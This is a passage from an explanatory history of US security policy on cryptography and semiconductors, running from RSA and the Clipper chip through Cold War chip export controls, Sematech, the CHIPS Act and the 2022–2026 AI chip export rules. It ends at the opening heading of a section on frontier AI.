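With the small primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 work. The message 4 is encrypted by dividing 4³ = 64 by 33 and keeping the remainder, 31. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An outsider who could split n into its two primes could calculate d, so real users choose primes of a hundred digits or more. The owner of d can also use it to sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with e.

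GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found these methods first. James Ellis showed there in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks devised a version of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange soon afterwards. GCHQ published none of this until December 1997. Secrecy kept the agency about six years ahead on the idea and four on a working system, but it could not stop outside researchers from making the same discoveries independently.

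### The dispute over publication

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research and encourages scientists to publish it, had paid for some of this work. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. NSF lawyers had looked into a similar claim two years earlier and found no legal basis for it. The foundation agreed to send the NSA relevant grant proposals for technical comment, but its programme officer, Fred Weingarten, said he would not accept secret objections.

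That July, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was planning a symposium in Ithaca, New York. Without mentioning his employer, he warned that some of the papers on cryptography might need government approval under the arms export rules. The journal *Science* soon reported where he worked. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the IEEE went ahead, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from the universities. The government took no action. The Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, though others at the NSA had also been considering using export law to stop publication.

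In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required prior approval to disclose cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. The public did not learn of this opinion until a congressional hearing in 1980.

Patent law gave the NSA a stronger tool, the secrecy order. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor whose research the NSF had funded. Six months later the Patent Office forbade Davida to reveal the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons and did not say whether he could appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who hoped to sell a cheap voice scrambler, also received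 an order. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle one in October.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA at about the time Meyer sent his letter, blamed too little attention to how the government applied the law. He required a board of senior NSA employees to approve any new request for secrecy. By 1980 the agency had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

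### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Inman first tried to get a stronger law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. Neither Congress nor the White House showed much interest, so he tried persuasion. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned of serious dangers to the national interest if cryptographic information spread unchecked inside the United States, but also proposed a dialogue with academics.

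Wallerstein sets out the NSA's concerns about publishing cryptographic research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, or realise that their existing ones were weak. Publication might also expose American codes, which stay in use for decades; in 1982 the government still had some encoding equipment from soon after the Second World War. But too much secrecy could also weaken national security, because American businesses needed strong ciphers to protect the computers they increasingly depended on from sabotage by foreign agents.

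In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The members did not seek security clearances. They accepted as a working hypothesis that some restraint was needed, but rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Submitting a paper and accepting the outcome would both be voluntary. Davida, the only dissenter, thought officials could not reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems,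 and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, nevertheless declared the system a failure and called for legislation. The low number of objections suggests that the scheme did little harm to research, but also that it protected few secrets. The discoveries that worried the NSA most were already in print, and the agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one highly competent agency to read them.

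The NSA also tried to influence research by funding it. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not support parts of his proposal, because the NSA wanted to pay for them. The NSF approved the grant that December, but required him to give officials up to 60 days to review any results that might need classification before he released them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a change. The NSA started its own programme of unclassified grants, and Hellman was one of the first to apply.

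### Export controls at home and abroad

The government could not easily restrain research, but it could still restrict the export of products. Cryptography was on the munitions list, even when it ran on an ordinary office computer, so exporting it required a licence. Licences could take months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, whom a manufacturer selling through dealers often did not know.

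Export controls also weakened the encryption sold to Americans. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A separate, stronger version for the home market would cost more and draw attention to the weakness of the export version, so many companies sold weak encryption everywhere. The government achieved this without asking Congress to regulate the domestic use of cryptography, which Congress was unlikely to do.

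In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed on quicker approval for products with keys no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a personal computer of 1992 could break one by brute force in about a month. A 56-bit DES key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. That is 65,536 times as many, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years.

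Even weak encryption could hinder an intelligence agency if enough people used it. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few messages are encrypted, but when many are, recording them all fills the interceptor's disks before anyone knows which ones matter.

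By the late 1990s DES itself was vulnerable. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine. The machine cost $200,000 according to MIT CSAIL's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, but about $130,000 according to *Data Encryption Standard* by NIST (the successor to the National Bureau of Standards), a figure that may leave out labour. The 56-hour search was lucky, because the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. The average search took about 4.5 days.

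| Key length | Possible keys | Personal computer of 1992 | EFF machine of 1998, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | About a month | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5,500 years | 4.5 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 92 billion years | 207,000 years |

The table's figures hold only if each machine tests keys at the same speed for every key length. The last row shows why the government wanted a way to decrypt messages without brute force when it offered the public an 80-bit cipher.

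### Clipper

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. The government would allow the chip to be exported. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts, giving one to each of two federal agencies. This arrangement was called key escrow. At the start of each call, the chip sent a "law enforcement access field" containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect the two parts, rebuild the permanent key and decrypt the conversation.

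The system had to prevent people from using Skipjack with the access field disabled. The receiving chip therefore would not decrypt a call unless the field passed a test based on a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed that 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, so he could generate random fields until one passed. Police who decoded that field would find only a useless key. This took about 42 minutes on average on Blaze's test equipment, which was too long for starting a phone call but acceptable for computer files or email.

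The flaw let users keep Clipper's strong cipher while evading the government's access. It did not let outsiders read Clipper messages, but that would have done less harm to the policy. Industry and civil liberties groups already opposed the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. The administration adopted Clipper as a federal standard, but few people bought it.

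### PGP, *Bernstein* and the 1996 transfer

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that protected email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated him, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily turn back into a computer file. The government did not try to stop publication, so officials were controlling code on a disk but not the same code on paper.

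Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this distinction. He wanted to publish an encryption algorithm electronically and sued instead of applying for an export licence, arguing that the First Amendment protected source code as speech. He won in a federal district court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals also ruled for him. His victories set no lasting precedent, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. They never heard it, because the government changed its rules and asked the court to declare the case moot.

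Congress had asked the National Research Council to review the whole policy. According to the National Academy of Sciences (1994), Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the committee, and its members included Ann Caracristi, the NSA's deputy director from 1980 to 1982. Thirteen of the 16 members received security clearances. The committee's 1996 report surprised many critics, who had expected such a group to support the administration. It concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, that companies should be able to export DES easily, and that the public could reasonably debate the policy without access to classified information. The NSA had long argued that outsiders would agree with it if they had the same information, but most of the committee had been allowed access to that information and still disagreed.

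The administration relaxed its export controls slowly. At the end of 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain keys. Exporters suspected that little would change, because the staff who handled encryption licensing also moved to Commerce and the Justice Department gained a role in the decisions. In 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let companies export stronger ones to banks and some other industries in dozens of countries.

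Late in 1998 American negotiators persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that had replaced the Cold War export committee CoCom, to control exports of mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. The American government hoped that countries with looser rules would now restrict these products. Then a report for the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking allies. Many Europeans concluded that it was spying on their companies and became less willing to help limit encryption that could protect them.

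On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would largely abandon limits on key length. Under rules issued on 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products of any strength after a one-time technical review. They could also sell non-retail products, including equipment designed to protect communications networks, to commercial customers, but still needed approval to sell them to foreign governments. In July, after the European Union had removed most controls among its members and close partners, the United States dropped licence requirements for the same countries.

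### Why the government gave way

Strong encryption had spread abroad well before the reversal. The DES standard was public from 1977, and foreign companies were using it widely by the early 1990s. Open-source software, which anyone may copy and alter, weakened the controls further because a programmer overseas could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it. But foreign supply alone did not force a change. The law on munitions did not require officials to consider whether a refusal would keep a product from a buyer, and they had maintained the controls for years after alternatives appeared.

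Commercial pressure better explains the timing. The growth of the internet gave companies a large market for secure payments and communications, and their losses gave members of Congress a reason to act. By September 1999, a bill to relax the controls had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. Diffie and Landau argue in their 2002 article that the administration gave in so that it could write the new rules itself, and that Vice President Al Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser controls, but the dates fit their account. The law that returned commercial satellites to the munitions list also took effect in 1999, so legislators had not turned against export controls in general.

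Restricting exports also made the American military's own computers harder to protect. The Pentagon wanted to save money by using ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers would not build strong encryption into it if they could not sell the same product abroad.

The courts probably mattered less. Bernstein's victories concerned source code, so they would not necessarily have let companies export the finished products they wanted to sell. But they created a risk that the Supreme Court would strike down part of the system, and the rules of 2000 included special provisions for source code. The change of policy also let the government avoid a final ruling.

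A more suspicious explanation is that the NSA had found other ways to read the messages. It approved the 2000 rules, which kept some control over equipment for national networks and governments, the equipment that interested it most. ScienceBlogs' *How the NSA weakened an encryption device* describes an earlier case, a Dutch pocket teletype that used DES until the NSA had the maker substitute a cipher that was easy to crack. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that after losing the public fight of the 1990s the agency had secretly spent billions of dollars on defeating encryption. These methods may have made the reversal easier for the NSA to accept, but they do not show that it wanted the change, and the order of events in the *Times* account suggests that much of the effort was a response to defeat.

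After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

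## Semiconductors, 1958 to 2026

The US government relaxed its encryption controls in 2000 and has largely kept them that way. Its policy on semiconductors, the materials such as silicon used to make computer chips, has changed more often. The armed forces and the space programme bought nearly all the first chips. Officials then treated chips as a security problem in the 1970s and 1980s, lost interest in the 1990s, and returned to the subject from 2017.

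American officials worried that a rival might use American chips or know-how to build better weapons, and that American forces might come to rely on foreign suppliers who could cut them off. The worry about rivals' weapons usually leads to export controls, which cost chip companies sales. The worry about dependency leads to subsidies and protection, which chip companies tend to welcome.

### The first customers

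Bell Telephone Laboratories invented the transistor, an electronic switch and amplifier, in 1947 with its own money. According to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in the industry, Bell's managers were so afraid the military would classify the device that they told the armed services only a week before announcing it publicly.

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an early version in 1958, and the next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce chips. Kilby had no government funding, though he knew the military wanted smaller electronics. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for their own approach to making electronics smaller, but none had chosen the one that succeeded.

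The first chips were slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided not to use chips in its new System/360 computers. But low weight and power consumption justified the high price in a rocket. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. Slomovic's figures show that other customers quickly followed.

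| Year | US chip sales ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% |

Federal purchases grew almost 29-fold in six years, but private demand grew faster. The early shares are estimates, and Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military share of 1964 sales at only about 65 percent. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a claim that NASA alone was buying 60 percent of American chips by the mid-1960s. That share is hard to believe if it refers to the chips' value. Fairchild, a major supplier, shipped about 100,000 chips for Apollo in 1964. Even at the 1961 price of $32 each, the chips would have cost $3.2 million, or about 8 percent of 1964 sales.

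By 1971 the price of a chip had fallen to $1.25. Government orders started this decline by giving chip makers experience, which helped them waste less material. The government also paid in instalments as work progressed, and it wanted a second supplier for important parts, which spread know-how between companies. Noyce estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development.

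In 1973 the federal government bought only 6 percent of all American semiconductors, and many companies no longer wanted its business. The armed forces needed chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and wanted to keep buying the same design for decades. In 1979 the Pentagon began paying for advanced military chips through its Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, whose cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Officials restricted commercial use of the results because they feared that Soviet engineers would copy them. The restrictions annoyed the contractors, who had invested some $300 million of their own. Intel had refused to take part from the start. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips.

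### The Bucy report and manufacturing know-how

In the 1970s, relations with the Soviet Union improved and trade grew. Communist governments increasingly wanted to buy factories and training rather than finished goods. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, set up a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments. Gordon Moore of Intel served on its semiconductor subcommittee. The task force's report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), concluded that the government should concentrate on controlling exports of design and manufacturing know-how and that everything else was secondary.

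A country that learns to make a product, rather than just buying it, can improve it and apply the same skills to other things. The seller cannot take this knowledge back. Bucy's task force thought that engineers could rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. This was especially true of semiconductors, because a finished chip reveals its layout but not the temperatures, timings and chemical purity that determine how many of the chips on a silicon wafer will work.

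The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. Complete factories and licences with extensive teaching were at the top, and trade exhibits were at the bottom. It recommended concentrating on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for design and manufacturing;
- "keystone" equipment, the specialised machine that completes a production line when everything else on it is ordinary;
- products that come with advanced training in how to operate, apply or maintain them.

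In return, the government would free most ordinary products from controls, since their licence applications took up much of officials' time. The task force also distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs. If both countries were steadily improving the same technology, controls could only prolong the American lead, and officials should relax them as the gap closed. If the United States had made a breakthrough, officials should protect every important part of it.

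Companies that exported finished products had an obvious interest in this proposal, but it would have restricted them too. The task force complained that some American firms, attracted by large cash payments, were selling know-how that their competitors considered proprietary.

Congress adopted Bucy's three categories almost word for word in the *Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979), which made the secretary of defense responsible for a list of militarily critical technologies, with the main emphasis on those categories. The act also barred controls on goods when goods of comparable quality were freely available abroad, unless the president decided that security required them. Bucy had offered stricter controls on know-how in exchange for looser controls on products, but the government mostly took the stricter controls. The Pentagon's list ran to hundreds of pages, and the government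 continued to restrict products such as fast computers. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had made loosening controls politically harder. In April 1982 a CIA report, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) reproduced in an information pack, described a "massive, well planned" Soviet effort to acquire Western technology, approved at the highest levels of the party and government.

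### Japan and the fear of dependency

By the mid-1980s Japan, an American ally, had become the more urgent rival. In the market for chips that companies sell to others, the American share fell from nearly 60 percent in 1975 to an estimated 45 percent or less in 1986, while Japan's rose from 20 percent to slightly above the American share. The change was greatest in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. The world market share of American companies that sold these chips fell from nearly 100 percent to less than 5 percent in little over a decade.

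These figures come from the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), by a new task force under Norman Augustine, the president of the defence contractor Martin Marietta. The task force thought that blaming unfair Japanese behaviour was an oversimplification. Japanese companies had invested about 35 percent of their sales revenue in plant and equipment, compared with 20 percent for their American competitors, and had also spent more on research. Most were divisions of large electronics groups, which could support them through bad years.

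American chip makers had already sought protection. In a trade agreement signed in September 1986, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost. In a confidential side letter, it also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987, President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. Memory prices rose, which hurt American computer makers and gave Japanese memory makers large profits.

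In October 1986 Fujitsu, a Japanese computer and chip maker, proposed to buy 80 percent of Fairchild. The U.S. secretaries of commerce and defense objected, although Schlumberger, an oil-services company with French roots, had owned Fairchild since 1979. The government had no clear legal power to stop the sale, but Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. National Semiconductor, an American competitor, bought Fairchild later that year.

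Augustine's task force had delivered its findings while the Fairchild dispute was going on. Its reasoning went from weapons to foreign suppliers in eight steps:

1. American forces depend on superior technology to win.
2. Electronics can do more than any other technology to give them that superiority.
3. Leadership in electronics depends on semiconductors.
4. Leadership in semiconductors depends on competitive production in high volumes.
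5. The commercial market pays for those volumes.
6. American companies are losing high-volume commercial production.
7. Technological leadership will soon follow production abroad.
8. American defence will soon depend on foreign sources for the most advanced chips.

The task force called the existing dependence modest, though up to "several tens of percent" of the chips in the newest weapons came from abroad or were packaged and tested there. It did not consider buying foreign chips a critical problem if American companies could replace them in time. It was more worried that the industry would move to countries where Soviet agents could easily obtain the technology. The Pentagon accounted for less than a tenth of world sales, so its purchases alone could not keep American producers in business.

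The task force's argument was weakest at steps four and seven, where it assumed that DRAM drove advances in all chip technology and that other products would follow it abroad. Intel gave up DRAM in 1985 and became the world's largest chip company by making microprocessors. In 1993 American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market, although most memory production stayed in Asia.

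### Sematech and the takeover law

The task force wanted the Pentagon to give about $200 million a year to a manufacturing institute run by American chip companies. The industry was planning a similar body, which became Sematech, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Congress provided about $100 million a year through the Pentagon, and Slomovic puts the 14 member companies' contribution at $150 million. Noyce became Sematech's chief executive. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described the consortium's goal as world leadership in chip manufacturing by 1993.

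The American recovery came on schedule, but it is hard to say how much Sematech contributed. Supporters credit the consortium with improving the equipment that American factories used and getting rival companies to agree on what they needed from suppliers. But the recovery also owed much to microprocessors, the slump in Japan and cheap South Korean memory chips, which took business from Japanese producers. GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuits on silicon, closed in 1993 despite Sematech's help. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that the consortium led its members to spend less on research. This may mean that members stopped duplicating each other's work, but it also suggests that they could have paid for Sematech themselves. In 1994 Sematech's board decided to take no federal money after the 1996 fiscal year, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent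 History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

The Fairchild dispute had a longer legal effect. In August 1988 Congress passed the Exon–Florio amendment, which let the president block a foreign takeover of an American company if it threatened national security, without having to declare an emergency. Presidents seldom used this power at first, but the possibility that they might discouraged some buyers. In 2017 President Trump used it to stop a fund with Chinese state backing from buying Lattice Semiconductor.

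Critics at the time saw the industry's influence in the security argument. Tech Monitor reported in early 1987 that IBM was leading the campaign for a cooperative while newspapers were publicising the Augustine findings. That March, Augustine testified at the U.S. Senate hearing *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987) on the same day as Noyce, who spoke for the industry's trade association. Slomovic describes how chip makers lobbied for protective trade laws. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports* accepted that dependence was dangerous but opposed putting the military at the centre of industrial policy.

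Augustine had expected this objection and wrote that it would be unfortunate if the Pentagon withheld support because commercial companies would also benefit. He ran a company that bought chips and did not depend on selling them, and the fall in market share was real. The industry's interests therefore explain the remedy better than they explain the alarm about dependency. Chip companies already wanted money and protection, and the dependency argument gave the Pentagon a reason to provide the money.

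### The quiet 1990s

Both worries faded after 1990 as the Soviet Union collapsed and Japanese chip makers lost ground. CoCom, the Western export-control committee, had begun to relax its rules for China in 1985 and agreed in June 1990 to rewrite its list of restricted industrial goods, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). CoCom closed in 1994. Congress let the 1979 export law lapse repeatedly, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls in force.

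As a precaution, the NSA opened its own chip plant in 1990, which National Semiconductor ran. From 2004 the Pentagon paid IBM to maintain a secure supply of advanced chips. But many American companies were closing their factories and sending their designs to manufacturers abroad, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In 2015 IBM handed its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which the government of Abu Dhabi owned. The Institute for Defense Analyses took part in a government study of whether foreign manufacturers would sell the Pentagon their newest technology and whether the Pentagon could trust that their chips had not been tampered with.

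Dependence therefore grew in the years when officials paid it least attention. In Kingdon's terms, the problem remained, but it had no powerful sponsor. Chip companies were saving money by manufacturing abroad and had no reason to repeat their 1987 warnings.

### China and the return of security treatment

In 2014 the Chinese government announced a plan to build a leading chip industry, which American analysts expected to cost about $150 billion over ten years. On 6 January 2017, two weeks before Barack Obama left office, his council of science advisers warned that Chinese subsidies and demands for technology threatened American companies and national security. Paul Otellini, who co-chaired the council's working group, had been chief executive of Intel, and several other members came from other chip companies. The group mainly recommended that the United States innovate faster. It also wanted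 to resist Chinese policies, but doubted that the United States could stay ahead simply by slowing China down.

The new administration soon learned how powerful export controls could be. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had illegally sold American technology to Iran and then misled investigators. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it, and within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations because it could not replace their chips and software. President Trump then intervened, and the department lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a large penalty. The ban had shown that China depended on foreign technology too, and it gave Chinese leaders a new reason to develop their own suppliers.

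The government took a harder line with Huawei, a larger Chinese company. In a 2018 defence law, Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. In May 2019 the Commerce Department required licences for American exports to Huawei, but foreign factories could still make its chips. In 2020 the department extended its rules to chips made abroad with American tools or software, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. The government was now using Bucy's keystone equipment to control products made in other countries.

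Dependency became a concern again during the COVID-19 pandemic, when chip shortages stopped car production lines. A Defense Science Board task force later wrote in *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* that the pandemic had shown how fragile important supply chains were. Most of the world's most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Congress had authorised factory subsidies in January 2021 but did not fund them until August 2022, when it passed the CHIPS and Science Act. The act provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing. Companies that took the money had to limit their expansion in China for ten years. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) links the act to President Joe Biden's difficulty in passing his domestic programme, because rivalry with China could justify spending that Congress would otherwise refuse.

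### The controls of 7 October 2022

Two months after the CHIPS Act, which dealt mainly with American dependence on foreign chips, the government turned to China's military capability. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, chips for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping to produce advanced chips at Chinese plants.

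An AI chip needed a licence if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and reached 4,800 on this measure:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992. Nvidia quickly designed a version for China with the same processing speed but slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a limit based on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only 2,368 but had fast memory, which made it useful for running trained AI models. Peak speed was a poor measure of what the chip could do, as it had often been for computers under the old limits.

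The bureau named AI because it expected the technology to improve weapons design, military planning and autonomous weapons, and because the Chinese government used it for surveillance. Chips were also easier to control than software or researchers. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the American think tank IAPS, compares computing power to oil and estimates that Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market and that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. The Dutch and Japanese governments added their own equipment controls in 2023.

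American aims had also changed. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a few generations ahead was no longer enough in some technologies, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Bucy's task force would have relaxed controls on steadily improving technologies as the gap closed, but Sullivan's policy set no point at which controls would be relaxed.

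### Loosening and tightening, 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration issued its broadest chip rule, the "AI diffusion rule", on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on some AI models, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

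That April, however, the administration had blocked sales of the H20 to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American chips than go without them. The administration gave way in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Former officials from Trump's first administration called the decision a strategic mistake, and the Chinese government told its companies to buy domestic chips. To get permission to export, Huang had reversed the argument American chip makers made in 1987, when they warned about dependence on foreign chips to get protection from foreign competitors.

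Trade talks also affected the controls. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, minerals that American industry needs. After the two governments agreed on a truce, the bureau suspended its new rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

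In January 2026 the bureau loosened the chip controls further. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. The change covered Nvidia's H200, which scores nearly 16,000, more than three times the threshold for the 2022 controls. Exporters had to show that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity from American customers. According to the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

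The bureau tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies could avoid the chip controls by renting computing time in other countries, so the new 132-page rule restricted sales to overseas data centres that might serve them. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a higher than normal risk that the chips would be diverted (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The bureau called the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors. It skipped the usual public comment, and the rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

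Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of an affair with a business associate at Megaspeed, a company that had reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may have gone to China. The scandal increased concern about rented computing, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips* (2026). Officials are unlikely to have written 132 pages in a few days, so they probably already had a draft and were waiting for an occasion to release it, as Kingdon would predict. The department also formally repealed the diffusion rule and exempted companies with American headquarters across five hubs, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

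Whether the chip controls have worked is still in dispute. Phenomenal World points to R1, a strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. If DeepSeek built it without restricted chips, China did not need them, and if it used smuggled ones, the controls had failed. This argument omits the possibility that the controls may have made Chinese work slower and more expensive without stopping it. IAPS adds that companies with more efficient methods still buy more chips, because they use the savings to train larger models. It estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent. But private investment explains much of that gap, so the figures do not show how much the controls contributed.

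### The government as shareholder

Export policy went back and forth, but the US government steadily bought into chip companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of Intel for about $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had not yet received from the CHIPS Act and a related defence programme. Senator Todd Young, who had drafted the basis for the act, objected that Congress had never meant the money to be used to buy a large stake in a company.

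The Commerce Department kept investing anyway. In December 2025 it agreed to invest $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chip manufacturing. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in return for minority stakes (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). GlobalFoundries was to receive up to $300 million. By late October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* had counted 43 deals for shares, or for rights to buy them, across more than 40 companies in chips, minerals and other industries. The Intel stake had peaked at $61 billion and then fallen to about $41 billion.

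Officials describe the new stakes as non-controlling and say they give taxpayers a return. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) considers them bids for control, because the government did not buy them to rescue failing companies and has no plan to sell them. A minority shareholder usually cannot run a company, but the US government also sets export rules, awards subsidies and buys weapons, so managers have good reason to listen to it even if it has few formal powers as a shareholder.

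CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) reported in late November that the administration could take a stake in Nvidia next. The government would then profit from sales of the chips whose export it licenses.

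## Frontier AI, 2016 to March 2026

Between 2016 and early 2026, the American and Chinese governments both named AI a national priority and funded it. The US government began restricting exports of AI chips to China in 2022 but left AI models almost uncontrolled. An American company that trained one of the world's best models could still offer it to customers in most countries without a licence. The US government twice wrote binding rules for such models, but the first, a reporting requirement, lasted only about fifteen months, and officials never enforced the second, an export control.

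### The 863 Programme and China's 2017 plan

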